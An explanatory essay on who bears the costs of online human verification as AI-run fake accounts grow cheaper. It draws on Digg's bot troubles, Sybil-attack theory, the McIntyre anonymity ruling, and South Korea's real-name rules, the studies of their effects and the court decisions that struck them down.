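# Who bears the cost of verifying humans online as AI impersonation gets cheaper

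## What it means to verify a human online, and the kinds of cost

Verifying a human online means making an account holder prove something before a service lets them post, vote, buy or read. Some services require a legal name or an identity document, others a face or iris scan, and others only some sign that one living person is behind the account. They do this because anyone can open accounts for people who do not exist, and software, now usually an AI model, can run those accounts convincingly and more and more cheaply. The same requirements apply to people who have done nothing wrong, including some with good reasons to keep their names private.

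Digg, a site where members post links and vote on them, struggled with bots when it relaunched in early 2026. Kevin Rose, who founded the original Digg, and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its rival Reddit, had bought the site the year before. According to PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026), they ran it for several months as paid early access, opened it to everyone in January and closed it two months later. In a letter quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers noticed at once that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Within hours of the launch, the staff were facing AI agents and automated accounts. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Mezzell also blamed Digg's failure to find a place against established rivals. But Digg depended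 on votes, and Mezzell told Reuters that a community site has lost its foundation once it can't trust them.

If Digg had decided to check everyone, it would first have had to decide what to ask for. Reddit faced that choice the same month, and PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that it chose to check only accounts that behave suspiciously. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wanted to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", as quoted by Slashdot. But what Reddit asks for also depends on where its members live, because it expects to ask some of them for government ID in Britain, Australia and some US states, where age laws may require it.

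### Four questions

A site may check any of four things about its members, and a check that settles one often doesn't settle the others.

| What the site wants to know | A check built for it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a person? | A puzzle, or a fingerprint or face scan on the user's own phone | One person with many accounts |
| Has the site already counted this person? | A credential limited to one per person | A real person posing as someone else |
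| Is this a particular named person? | An identity document matched to a face | Forged or purchased documents |
| Is this person old enough? | Proof of an age threshold | One adult with many accounts |

Huffman's preferred check shows the gap between the first two rows. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) reports an interview in which Huffman called Face ID and Touch ID the lightest option, since a human has to look at or touch something. This gives a site some evidence that a person is present, but the same person can approve many accounts.

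Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person whom the site has not already counted. It stops one person from opening many accounts, but not from using a false name. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential of this kind that reveals nothing else about its holder, and they acknowledge this limit. They imagine a company that makes video avatars. A customer can prove to the company that they are one real person and then order an avatar of somebody else. The company can ban the customer only after finding out, though the customer could not then return with a new account, which most sites cannot prevent now. A holder could also have an AI agent use a single verified dating profile to run a romance scam.

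Identity verification ties an account to a legally identified person. A passport, for example, gives a site a name, a birth date and a number it can use to spot duplicates. Adler and colleagues object that such checks collect a person's identity when the site only needs to know that the person exists. The checks can also be fooled, because AI tools can produce a plausible selfie of a person holding a driver's licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

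Age checks are the narrowest kind of verification. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a proposal for admitting people to websites without naming them, describes the European Union's age-verification app, which can receive proofs of age in batches and use each proof once. This makes it harder for sites to track a person, but it also means that one adult could use ten proofs to open ten accounts. A fifteen-year-old gets no proofs, despite being a real person.

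### Names, crowds and Douceur's result

Anonymity means avoiding identification. A pseudonym is a lasting name that is not publicly tied to its holder's legal identity, so a pseudonymous writer, unlike an anonymous one, has a reputation to lose. But Kaye (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, warned that pseudonyms alone give little protection, because governments and others with the skill can use digital traces to identify the person behind one.

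A sockpuppet is an account posing as a separate person who does not exist, whether a human or a machine runs it. A synthetic account presents itself as a person but runs on software. Pseudonyms and sockpuppets can look alike to outsiders. Madison, Hamilton and Jay shared the name "Publius" when they published the Federalist Papers, whereas a sockpuppeteer poses as several people. A strict limit of one account per person would have restricted Benjamin Franklin, who used many pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues allow for such uses by suggesting that a site could let each person hold, say, three accounts with no visible link between them.

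In a Sybil attack, somebody gains influence in a system by posing as many participants. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, a Microsoft researcher. He asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers were really different participants. It can rely on a trusted agency, on its own tests, or on the word of other strangers. Douceur examined the last two options, assuming there was no trusted agency.

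When a computer tests users itself, two strangers can prove they are separate participants only by doing something that one could not do alone. The computer therefore sets each of them a task that uses up scarce resources, such as a hard calculation. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If an old phone must be able to solve the puzzle, anyone who rents the computing power of a thousand old phones can create a thousand false members. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass one after another, without limit.

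A system that requires *q* existing members to vouch for each newcomer can still admit false identities. An attacker who gets *q* false members in can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. If honest members run their checks at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of *q*. With 1,000 honest members and ten required to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can create 1,000/10 = 100 false identities.

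Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system can expect to meet. All participants would need nearly equal resources, they would all have to test one another at the same time, and the number of participants required to vouch for a new identity would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants.

The paper is about computers, but the puzzles that websites set for people follow the same logic. A CAPTCHA, a test with distorted letters or pictures, limits access by requiring human attention, which people have in roughly equal amounts. That equality did not last, because by 2010, Porcelli notes, a market was reselling human labour to solve the puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand. Programs can now solve them too.

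The authority in Douceur's result can also be hard to notice. A system that tells machines apart by network address depends on whoever allocates addresses, and one that uses keys built into hardware depends on the manufacturer. A forum that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies, which never promised to give each person only one. Douceur showed that an authority is necessary but, as *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, did not explain how it could limit each person to one identity.

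### Six kinds of cost

Every check that someone online is human imposes a cost on someone, whatever the check asks for. The costs that matter here are exposure to retaliation, exclusion, self-censorship, data leaks, time and friction, and money. They can fall on the user, the platform, the state or the attacker, depending largely on how the check is designed.

Retaliation harms the user, and nobody else can take on that harm afterwards. A platform can pay a fine for exposing a dissident but can't make the dissident unknown again. Self-censorship harms the same person before any retaliation has happened, and it also harms the readers who would have wanted to hear from them. Kaye argued that fear of disclosure probably deters people even from searching and browsing. That claim isn't based on measurement, and the effect is hard to measure because unwritten posts leave no record.

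Exclusion is easier to see. Adler and colleagues note that subscription fees are hardest on people with low incomes. According to Porcelli, sites most often challenge people who share a network address, above all users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Exclusion can also be indirect, when platforms pass a burden imposed by the state on to their users. Kaye writes that if a state makes websites liable for anonymous comments, some may demand real names, and small independent sites that can't afford to screen comments may stop accepting comments altogether.

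A service can leak users' documents only if it stores them. If someone steals them, the users suffer the harm, though a law can make the platform or its contractor pay damages.

A site would like attackers to bear the costs of verification, which are time, money and exclusion. A fee of one dollar per account costs an honest member $1 and the owner of 10,000 fake accounts $10,000. But a profitable fraudster can afford a fee that a poor user can't. Porcelli makes a similar objection to accepting phone numbers and existing accounts as proof, because each one costs an attacker the same as it costs anyone else. The state can pay some of the monetary cost, as it does in the European Union, where the law requires every member country to offer residents a free digital identity wallet.

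Failing to verify humans also harms people. Digg's staff lost their jobs and its members lost the site. Adler and colleagues list people whom fake dating profiles lured into costly and sometimes dangerous situations. They also cite a 2017 US government consultation on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments, which competed with those from real people. Real people are also harmed when others dismiss them as bots. Anonymous speakers have trouble rebutting this because the obvious way is to give their names. They would benefit from a check that confirmed only that they were human.

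### Anonymous speech and its critics

The best-known legal defence of anonymous speech began in April 1988, when Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school levy at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Ohio law required a name and address on campaign literature, but while some of her leaflets carried her name, others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official who supported the levy warned her, and she came back the next evening with more. Voters rejected the levy twice before passing it. Five months later, the same official filed a complaint, and the state elections commission fined her $100. She died while the case was going through the courts, and her executor continued it.

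In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for McIntyre, who had challenged Ohio's ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. The majority wrote that people leave their names off because they fear economic or official retaliation, fear ostracism, or value their privacy. Some also want readers to judge the argument before the author. The majority reasoned that an unknown private citizen's name tells readers little. It added that Ohio could punish fraud directly and had not shown why the ban would help against liars, who can sign a false name. The Court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" and gave the secret ballot as the best example of the tradition of political anonymity.

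The ruling restrains governments, so it does not stop a private forum from asking its members to identify themselves. The majority also granted that anonymity can shelter fraud, and that a narrower identification rule might survive. McIntyre presented her unsigned leaflets as the views of a group, though she had acted alone apart from some help from her son and a friend. That probably did little harm in a school car park. But while readers can see that a leaflet is unsigned and discount it, they cannot see that a hundred "concerned parents" online are one person. The Court's reasons for protecting people who withhold their names give much less support to one person posing as many.

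Kaye's report extended the defence of anonymity to international law and the internet. States drafting the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on free expression, rejected a proposal to add the words "anonymity is not permitted", partly because an author might need the protection and partly because the words might have outlawed pen names. Kaye concluded that any restriction on anonymity must have a clear basis in law, serve one of a few legitimate aims, and be the least intrusive means that would work. In Kaye's view, blanket bans fail that test, and states should not make identification a condition of using online services. These recommendations are not binding. Kaye acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights permits limits on anonymity where they are necessary, and the court had upheld an Estonian news site's liability for defamatory comments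 by anonymous readers.

Scalia's dissent in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995) is the sharpest statement of the accountability argument. He argued that people who must sign what they write lie less, and are more civil because few want their names on something nasty. A signing rule is also easy to enforce, because an official can see at a glance that a leaflet has no name on it, while proving a leaflet false takes work. Courts already granted exemptions from disclosure laws to anyone who could show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. McIntyre had not shown this, and she had meant to put her name on every leaflet.

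The exemption is the weak part of this argument. To claim it, frightened people have to come forward and explain themselves to an authority before they speak, which may be what they are afraid of. The claim about lying and civility is stronger, and it concerns how people behave. Scalia's evidence was that 49 state legislatures had passed such laws, which shows that politicians believed it. South Korea tested whether people do behave better once someone has their name on file.

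## South Korea's real-name rule, 2004–2012: how it worked and what it changed

South Korea had two real-name rules. The first, passed in 2004, covered election talk on news sites. The second covered all kinds of posts on the country's biggest websites from July 2007 until August 2012, when the Constitutional Court struck it down. Both rules made people prove their legal name before they posted, but neither made sites show that name to readers. The Ohio law that McIntyre broke instead required the author's name on the leaflet but did not put it in any official file. A closer comparison, from Hwang (2006) in *韓国公職選挙法上のインターネット選挙掲示板実名制に関する憲法的小考*, is a country where nobody can use a printing shop without first proving who they are.

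### From election rumours to a general rule

Online supporters' clubs and news sites helped decide the 2002 presidential election by bringing out young voters. According to *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012), the campaign also brought widespread rumours and defamation. Hwang writes that politicians had seen that the internet could influence who won, and changed the election law before the general election of 15 April 2004, giving fairness as the official reason.

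The National Assembly added this first rule in an act of 12 March 2004, according to the legislative history in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등* (2021), a ruling on the same article of the election law. Later accounts variously date the rule to 2003, 2004 or 2005. News sites could accept opinions about an election only from people whose name and resident registration number matched. A site that didn't build the check risked a fine of up to 10 million won, about $8,800 at 2012 rates. It is less clear when sites started checking. Cho and Kim give 2005 as the first year. Hwang reports that news sites were already checking before the Assembly rewrote the rule in August 2005, and that they used credit agencies' records because the interior ministry had not opened its own register to them.

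The 2005 version was narrower, applying only during official campaign periods and only to posts for or against a party or candidate. Sites could no longer ask for resident numbers and had to use a method that the ministry supplied. Each checked post carried a mark reading "real name verified", and sites had to delete campaign posts without one. Readers could tell that a poster had been checked, but not who the poster was. The ministry kept the records, sorted by person and by website, and had to give them to the National Election Commission on request.

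Pressure for a wider rule came from attacks on private people. In the best-known case, a woman on the Seoul subway refused to clean up after her dog, and a witness posted photographs of her. Within days strangers had published her identity and her past, and were asking for information about her parents. Cho (2013), in *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet*, credits this case with turning public opinion in favour of verification. Her harassers were real people, and supporters of the rule hoped that such people would hold back if the victim or the police could trace them.

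The Assembly passed the general rule in January 2007, and it took effect on 27 July. The trade magazine 설비건설 reported the government's notice, which listed 1,150 public bodies and 35 companies. Sixteen of the companies ran portals and five ran sites for users' own videos and other content, all with at least 300,000 daily users. The other 14 ran news sites, for which the threshold was 200,000. The rule covered 37 sites in 2008, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2012), though Cho and Kim give that figure for 2007. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users for every kind of site. The number of sites covered rose to 153 that year and 167 in 2010, then fell to 146 in 2011.

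There are two explanations for the extension. APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, links it to online criticism of the government's beef-import negotiations in 2008. A TechCrunch article that Poynter (2012) quotes links it to the suicide of a national figure, which people partly blamed on online slander. APC's reading is not neutral, because its Korean member, Jinbonet, campaigned against the rule. But both explanations can be true, and a rule meant to protect people from slander would still have given the government a way to trace its critics.

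The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, did not apply the rule to blogs, personal homepages, members-only sites or social networks, which it treated as private. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* notes that Facebook and Twitter were exempt. Anyone who disliked the identity check could therefore post on an exempt site instead, which makes the rule's effects harder to measure.

### How the check worked

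To post on a covered site, a new user entered a legal name and a resident registration number, a 13-digit number the state assigns to citizens at birth. Koreans also use this number at banks and with employers. The site sent the details to a credit-rating agency, which compared them with its own records. Some checks also used a mobile phone or credit card number. If the details matched, the user could post, on most sites under a nickname. The law also allowed official digital certificates, faxed documents and checks in person, but these were impractical, so sites seldom used them.

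The site then had to keep the verification data for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterwards, so it might keep the data forever if nobody took the post down. Investigators could ask for the data. According to Cho and Kim, the maximum penalty for online libel was three years in prison or a fine of 20 million won. A site that defied an order to verify its users faced a fine of up to 30 million won.

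So other readers saw only a Korean user's pseudonym, while the site and the state could identify the person behind it. This protected people who feared their neighbours or employer, as long as the data did not leak, but it did much less for people who feared an official.

The check was a weak test of identity because a match showed only that a name and a number belonged together, not that they belonged to the person at the keyboard. Anyone who knew a relative's number, or had bought a stranger's, could pass. The decree required sites to verify users and to protect and keep the data. It did not limit how many accounts one person could hold, although a site that had every user's resident number could have set its own limit.

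People without a resident number, including foreigners and some Koreans living abroad, could not pass the usual check. According to Freedom House, foreign nationals had to contact each site's webmaster to confirm who they were.

Cho and Kim mention in a footnote that most large Korean sites had been checking resident numbers at sign-up for some time before 27 July 2007, and that existing members did not have to do anything further on that date. This matters for studies of the rule because many of the people whose behaviour researchers compared before and after that date had been traceable all along. For them, the change was that the law now required them to be traceable, and that newspapers and politicians were talking about the requirement.

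### Google's refusal

YouTube's Korean site had to verify its users after the government lowered the rule's threshold in 2009. Google, which owns YouTube, would have had to collect Korean users' identity details, or pay someone else to, and then store the results. APC reports that YouTube refused in April 2009. It blocked anyone whose country preference was South Korea from posting, which left no one it had to verify.

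The block depended on the user's country setting, so Korean users should have been able to avoid it by choosing another country. Some did not know this or did not want to switch. Three people who later challenged the rule in court tried to comment anonymously on YouTube's Korean site and two news sites in December 2009 and January 2010, and failed on all three. According to the court, all three sites asked for verification, which does not fit APC's account of YouTube. In both accounts, people who kept YouTube's Korean setting could not comment there anonymously.

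Google avoided holding a file of Korean identities by no longer letting its Korean users post, even those willing to verify. A domestic company could not do the same, because its business depended on Korean users. Media Today, a news site that the regulator added to the list in 2010, complained to the court that the checks were expensive to set up and that the inconvenience had driven away commenters and reduced revenue.

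### Whether people posted less

Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, compared the boards of a well-known community portal before and after July 2007. People wrote fewer posts and replies, deleted more of what they had written, and posted from fewer internet addresses. Fewer people wrote more than five posts a day, and more people wrote less than one. If the rule made people cautious, we would expect these changes. But Cho and Kim point out that the study had a small sample and covered only the ten days before and the ten days after the change.

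Cho and Kim's own data cover a much longer period. They collected 2,024,274 posts written between 2005 and 2010 on the politics forum of one of the country's top portals, where people used nicknames, as well as posts from the forum of a leading newspaper, which already displayed real names before the law. In the three weeks after the rule began, posts on the portal forum fell from 462 a day to 388, while the number of people posting barely changed, from 122 to 117. In the same weeks of 2006, posts had risen slightly. People seem to have kept posting, but less often.

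The dip did not last. The portal forum averaged 44,473 posts a month in the six months after the change, up from 18,269 in the six months before it. Cho and Kim conclude that participation depends more on the news than on the law. That is probably right, but it also limits what their figures can show. South Korea elected a president in December 2007, while 2006, their comparison year, had no presidential election. A campaign that more than doubles traffic could easily hide several thousand posts that nervous people decided not to write.

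### Whether people behaved better

To measure abuse, Cho and Kim searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions. The slanderous expressions included vulgar nicknames for the president and other politicians, and rude phrases people used against their opponents. Cho adds in a later, overlapping paper that most boards already blocked well-known swear words, so people misspelled them, and that the count included the misspellings.

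The comparison covers 60 days on either side of the change and the same period a year earlier, when there was no rule, so it uses a small part of the two million posts.

| Share of posts containing listed words | Early summer 2006 | Late summer 2006 | 2007, before the rule | 2007, after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal forum (nicknames), swearing | 5.95% | 6.68% | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal forum (nicknames), slander | 29.16% | 33.47% | 31.19% | 22.73% as printed; about 28% from the counts |
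| Newspaper forum (real names), swearing | 6.88% | 5.17% | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper forum (real names), slander | 21.62% | 17.84% | 18.85% | 17.67% |

Swearing on the portal forum fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, the year of the law, after rising by 0.73 points in 2006. Subtracting the 2006 change from the 2007 change gives a difference-in-differences estimate of −2.18 points, a large drop from a starting point of about 5%. Cho and Kim report that 22.73% of posts were slanderous in the weeks after the rule began, but dividing their count of 5,374 slanderous posts a month by the total of about 19,300 posts implied by their swearing figures gives about 28%. With that correction, slander still fell, after rising the year before, but by less than half as much as in the printed percentages.

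Frequent posters accounted for most of the improvement. Those who posted more than 15 times a month wrote a combined 323 posts with swear words per month before the rule and 150 after it, which accounts for more than half of the forum's total drop in such posts. They also account for nearly all of the drop in slanderous posts.

The rule changed little on the newspaper forum, where names had always been visible. That forum had less slander than the portal in all four periods. It had less swearing in two of them and more in the other two, including the weeks after the rule began. The two sites had different readers, so the comparison is rough, and it gives only mixed support to the idea that people slander and swear less when their names are shown.

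A forum can become more polite without anyone changing their behavior, if rude people leave and calmer ones arrive, so Cho and Kim also followed individuals. Of 199 people who swore on the portal forum in the month before the rule, about 32% swore again in the month after. For comparison, of 378 people who swore there in July 2006, about 30% swore again the next month. By this measure, the rule made no difference to people who were already swearing.

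They then split the 2007 users into six groups by how often they posted and fitted the model

y = α + β₁T + Σ βⱼTGⱼ + ε

Here y is 1 if a person swore again, T is 1 for the 2007 users, and Gⱼ is 1 for people in posting group *j*. By this model, people who posted once a month were 30 points less likely to swear again after the rule, and the heaviest posters were 28 points more likely. This comparison is a poor basis for doubting the forum-wide result, which it seems to contradict. G enters the model only when multiplied by T, so the model has no separate 2006 baselines for light and heavy posters and compares each 2007 group with everybody from 2006. People who post every day have far more chances to swear twice than people who post once a month, with or without the rule.

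Woo, Nah and Choi also found mixed results. After the rule, slander and swearing fell in replies but not in new posts. Almost all of that fall came in replies to posts that were themselves abusive, while abusive replies to inoffensive posts were as common as before. On that portal, the rule seems to have reduced retaliation but done little to stop people from starting quarrels. The shift towards occasional posters complicates this, because they swore most often, and their growing share of posters could have hidden a fall in each person's swearing.

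### The sites that stopped checking

In December 2011 the regulator announced that it would phase the rule out, and some sites stopped checking before it ended. This allowed Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, to compare sites with and without the check. They analyzed 13,219 political comments posted by 5,753 people on 26 news sites in the two weeks before the April 2012 general election. Five of the sites still verified commenters and 21 did not. They counted a comment as flaming if it contained any of 651 swear words and insults.

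Flaming made up 18.1% of comments on the sites that still verified people and 11.5% on the others. Cho and Kwon still found a gap of about six points after matching commenters by how much they wrote and whether they had logged in with a social-media account. The gap was widest among the heaviest commenters, who wrote nearly half of all comments on the verifying sites and about a fifth on the others.

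All 26 sites also let people log in through Facebook, Twitter or a similar service, which put their profile picture beside the comment and linked it to their page. Flaming appeared in 10.7% of comments from these accounts and 17.0% of the rest. Cho and Kwon think that people care more about how they look to their acquaintances than about a record that an official might one day request. That is plausible, but people chose whether to link an account, and anyone planning to write abuse had a good reason not to. When Cho and Kwon split commenters by how much they wrote, the effect was statistically clear only for those in the middle, with four to nine comments.

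They attribute the first result to the effort verification takes, which deters people with mild views but not committed partisans. Someone with a passing remark about a candidate won't type in a resident number to make it. The remaining commenters would be people with strong views who mostly agree with one another and are rude about everyone else.

The sites decided for themselves whether to keep checking identities. Cho and Kwon treat that choice as random, which is a lot to assume with only five sites on one side. A newspaper with an angry readership may have kept the check because its comments were already bad. The two weeks were also an official campaign period, when the older election rule still required news sites to verify anyone who backed or opposed a candidate. The study does not separate the two laws. Some of the sites without checks may have been ignoring the election rule, and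 they may have differed from the more cautious sites in other ways too.

Cho and Kim's 2007 comparison looked at one forum when the rule arrived, while Cho and Kwon's 2012 comparison looked at which news sites were ruder near the rule's end. The 2007 comparison is the better guide to the effect of introducing such a rule because it follows the same forum through the change. It is evidence of a modest fall in abuse over a few months on a forum with nicknames, but it leaves open whether anyone's habits changed. The 2012 comparison is a reason to doubt that the benefit lasted, and Cho and Kwon suggest that people may have been careful in the first months and then stopped thinking about the rule. But it is weak evidence that verification made people ruder.

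### The 0.9% figure

Critics of real-name rules often repeat that South Korea's reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, a figure cited more widely than any of these studies. Poynter took it from the July 2012 TechCrunch article, which attributed it to a study by the Korea Communications Commission. The passage Poynter quotes doesn't give the study's title or date, or make clear whether the fall was 0.9% of the malicious comments or 0.9 percentage points of all comments. The second would be several times larger if, say, one comment in ten was malicious. The passage also dates the election rule to 2003, a year too early.

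The Constitutional Court gave better support for the general point when it wrote that the commission's own research contained no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. The commission was defending the rule in that case, so it had good reason to present such evidence if it had any. But the court gave no figure, and the 0.9% should not be compared with Cho and Kim's percentages because they measure different things. Poynter also pointed out that TechCrunch had used Cho and Kim's study to argue that real names don't improve behaviour, although the two researchers had reported a significant drop in abuse across the forum as a whole.

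### What the studies leave out

These studies measured bad language, mostly from real people. If a campaign had used fifty sockpuppets to praise its candidate politely, every study would have counted their posts as clean. None of the researchers compared the number of accounts with the number of people behind them. Cho and Kim assumed that each nickname was a separate person, because changing one meant cancelling an account and registering again. That assumption is reasonable for a study of swearing, but it fails in a Sybil attack, where one person runs many accounts.

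The only evidence of the rule's effect on fake accounts is therefore how the check worked. It would have stopped someone who made up a name and number at random, and hindered someone who needed thousands of accounts. Anyone with a list of real names and numbers could still have passed, and in 2011 hackers stole the personal details of millions of Korean users.

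## Why Korea's court struck the rule down, and what remained by 2026

In July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. They took names, usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, along with encrypted passwords and encrypted resident registration numbers. The Korea Times reported that the two sites had 35 million users between them, in a country of about 50 million. The company did not yet know how many of them were affected, but 35 million became the usual figure. The regulator called it the country's biggest data breach so far. According to AP's *SKorea* (2011), the company traced the attack to network addresses in China.

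Anyone who decrypted the registration numbers could pass the real-name check by posing as a victim. Victims could not replace those numbers as easily as they could change a password.

The law blog Inside Privacy argued in *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* that the real-name law had made the breach worse. The law required sites to keep proof of identity, but most large sites were asking for registration numbers before it, so Nate and Cyworld would probably have held many of them anyway. By August the government was planning to scrap the rule, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011), but it still hadn't done so a year later, when the Constitutional Court struck the rule down.

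### The ruling of August 2012

All eight judges who heard the case ruled against the law on 23 August 2012. The Korea Communications Commission had argued that the law left anonymity intact because readers never saw a poster's name. It also said that privacy was not at stake when people chose to publish something, and that sites were verifying identities, not collecting data. The Constitutional Court defined anonymity more broadly, as a right to speak without disclosing one's identity to anyone, including the company that runs the site. But the judges rejected the claim that the law was a form of censorship, because no official read posts before they appeared.

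The judges then put the rule through four tests. It passed the first because preventing abuse, defamation and illegal posts is a legitimate aim. It also passed the second, which requires a measure to be suited to its aim, because people may take more care if they know that the police or a victim can find them, and a record of their identity helps the victim to sue. At this stage the judges considered only whether the rule could plausibly help, and left whether it had helped for later.

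The rule failed the third test, which asks whether a less restrictive measure would work. The police could already trace many authors through their network addresses. Victims could ask a site to delete or temporarily block a post, and seek damages or a prosecution. The judges conceded that a network address is little use when someone writes from another person's computer, but a real-name check has the same weakness when someone enters another person's name and number. They added that the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan managed without such a rule, relying mainly on voluntary self-policing by the industry or cooperation with it.

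The judges also thought the rule covered too much. As written, it applied even to people who only read a site, though the commission had never enforced it against them. The commission used visitor estimates from three research agencies to choose which sites to cover, but it was unclear whether those estimates should include foreigners or how to count someone who visited twice in a day. The judges thought the law put investigators' convenience first and treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

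The judges' preferred alternative, tracing network addresses, still lets the state find people and may give police the same name a real-name file would have. But police have to start from a particular post, and sites don't have to keep files on everyone else. This protects ordinary users from leaks more than it protects dissidents from the police.

The fourth test weighed the rule's benefits against its burdens. The judges found very little benefit, because the commission's own research showed no significant fall in abusive posts and anyone could avoid the check by using a foreign site. They named four groups that bore the burdens.

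- People who wanted to speak were likely to stay silent if they had to hand over a name and number without knowing exactly what the law prohibited. The judges thought this harmed democracy too, because anonymity lets people without power criticise the majority and the state.
- Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number in effect lost their freedom of expression altogether, the judges wrote.
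- Korean sites had to compete with foreign sites and social networks that did not have to check anyone. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reports that popular commentators and critics of the government had moved to services such as Google and Twitter.
- Everyone whose data the sites stored faced a greater risk of leaks, and of investigators using the data for purposes other than the original one.

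Lee also reports that observers thought the recent breaches influenced the decision. This is plausible because the ruling came a year after the Nate theft, but the judges discussed leaks only as a general risk.

The judges had no figures for how many people had stopped posting. They based their claim that the rule silenced people on how people are likely to behave. Cho and Kim's data, which showed a dip in posting followed by a surge, would neither have confirmed nor refuted that claim. But the judges held that a state restricting speech in advance must clearly show the public benefit, so the lack of good evidence counted against the rule. A case about fake accounts might have gone differently. The commission had defended the rule as a cure for abuse, so the judges never had to consider a check meant to stop one person from posing as a hundred.

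### The checks that survived

South Korea's 2012 court ruling ended the general real-name rule for large private sites but left several others in place, including one for online games and the older rule for election comments.

The decision also left investigators able to ask sites for user data they already held. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic group behind the case, had also challenged a law that let investigators request users' names, addresses and registration numbers without a warrant. The court dismissed that part because the law did not compel companies to answer. PSPD's *Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012) took this as good news and called on companies to stop answering. But a user's protection then depended on whether a company was willing to refuse the police.

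The court struck down the election rule on 28 January 2021. A news site had appealed against a fine for not checking the identities of people who backed or opposed candidates during a campaign, and voters and another news site had also filed complaints. In the court's summary, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the majority wrote that people would hold back criticism for fear of political retaliation, just when political speech matters most. They found that the state had relied on an abstract possibility that checks would reduce unlawful posts. Election law already punished slander against candidates, and the police could already identify offenders.

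Three justices dissented, arguing that the rule was narrow and left writers anonymous to everyone except the authorities. They also warned that people try to manipulate public opinion during campaigns, and that a false claim can spread too fast for debate to correct it before the vote. The 2012 judges had not discussed this problem. It is the better argument for a check, but it supports checking how many real people are commenting more than keeping a record of their names. A commenter who feared the winning party might not trust any public body with that record.

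The court did, however, uphold identity checks on boards that public bodies run. In June 2019 a man tried to post on the boards of the National Human Rights Commission, a Seoul district office and several public companies, all of which required him to verify his identity first. In December 2022, five justices voted to uphold that requirement and four to strike it down, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The court needs six votes to strike down a law, so the requirement would have survived even a 5–4 vote against it.

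The five judges in the majority reasoned that public boards deal with matters of common interest and are open to everyone, so their users have a greater responsibility, and that abuse could disrupt a public body's work. They also held that deleting posts or punishing authors afterwards could not achieve the aim as well as checking identity beforehand. In 2012, the court had considered much the same remedies sufficient for private sites. The four dissenters thought that anonymity needed stronger protection on public boards. They have a point when someone is reporting mistreatment by a district office, since that office would be asking for the person's name. The man had suggested a compromise: boards could accept unverified posts but label them, so that readers could discount them. At least in Choi's account, the majority addressed his other alternatives but not this one.

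Other identity checks happen before a person reaches a comment box. Phone companies must verify a subscriber's real name before opening a mobile line, under a law described in a case summary on legalengine.co.kr. In another case on the site, the court accepted that identity checks for adult material serve a legitimate purpose, since a website cannot inspect an identity card in person. The phone rule matters most for anonymous speech. Naver, the country's largest portal, asks for a mobile number when someone opens an account and allows up to three accounts per number. It doesn't need to identify commenters itself because the phone company has already verified the subscriber's name.

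### The identifier that replaced the registration number

Korean services now recognise people by "connecting information" (CI), a value made by encrypting a person's registration number. Each person has only one CI. 남궁 (2026), in *온라인 주민번호 'CI' 제도개선 제자리걸음…업계는 '유효기간제' 도입 촉구*, explains that it was meant to confirm identity and prevent duplicate sign-ups. It is better at preventing duplicates than the 2007 check, which put no limit on accounts, because a site can refuse a second account with the same CI.

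But a bank, a shop and a streaming service all receive the same value for the same customer. Anyone who obtains two of their databases can match the people in them, even if they used different names and email addresses. A value that differed from site to site would make this matching much harder and still let each site spot duplicates.

Like the registration number, the CI is very hard for a person to change or cancel. In August 2025 hackers took the records of 2.97 million customers from Lotte Card, a credit-card company. 남궁 cites estimates that attacks on phone companies and on Tving, a streaming service, exposed tens of millions of CIs. Criminals can use CIs in phishing messages or to take out loans in other people's names.

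Companies and experts asked the regulator to give CIs an expiry date, so that a stolen value would stop working when its owner received a new one. The regulator met industry representatives in March 2026 and still had no definite plan in September. Officials were working out whether they needed a new law or could amend a regulation, which would be quicker. The customs service had already amended its own regulation so that a similar code, which people use to import goods, expires after a year. It can also suspend a code that someone seems to be misusing.

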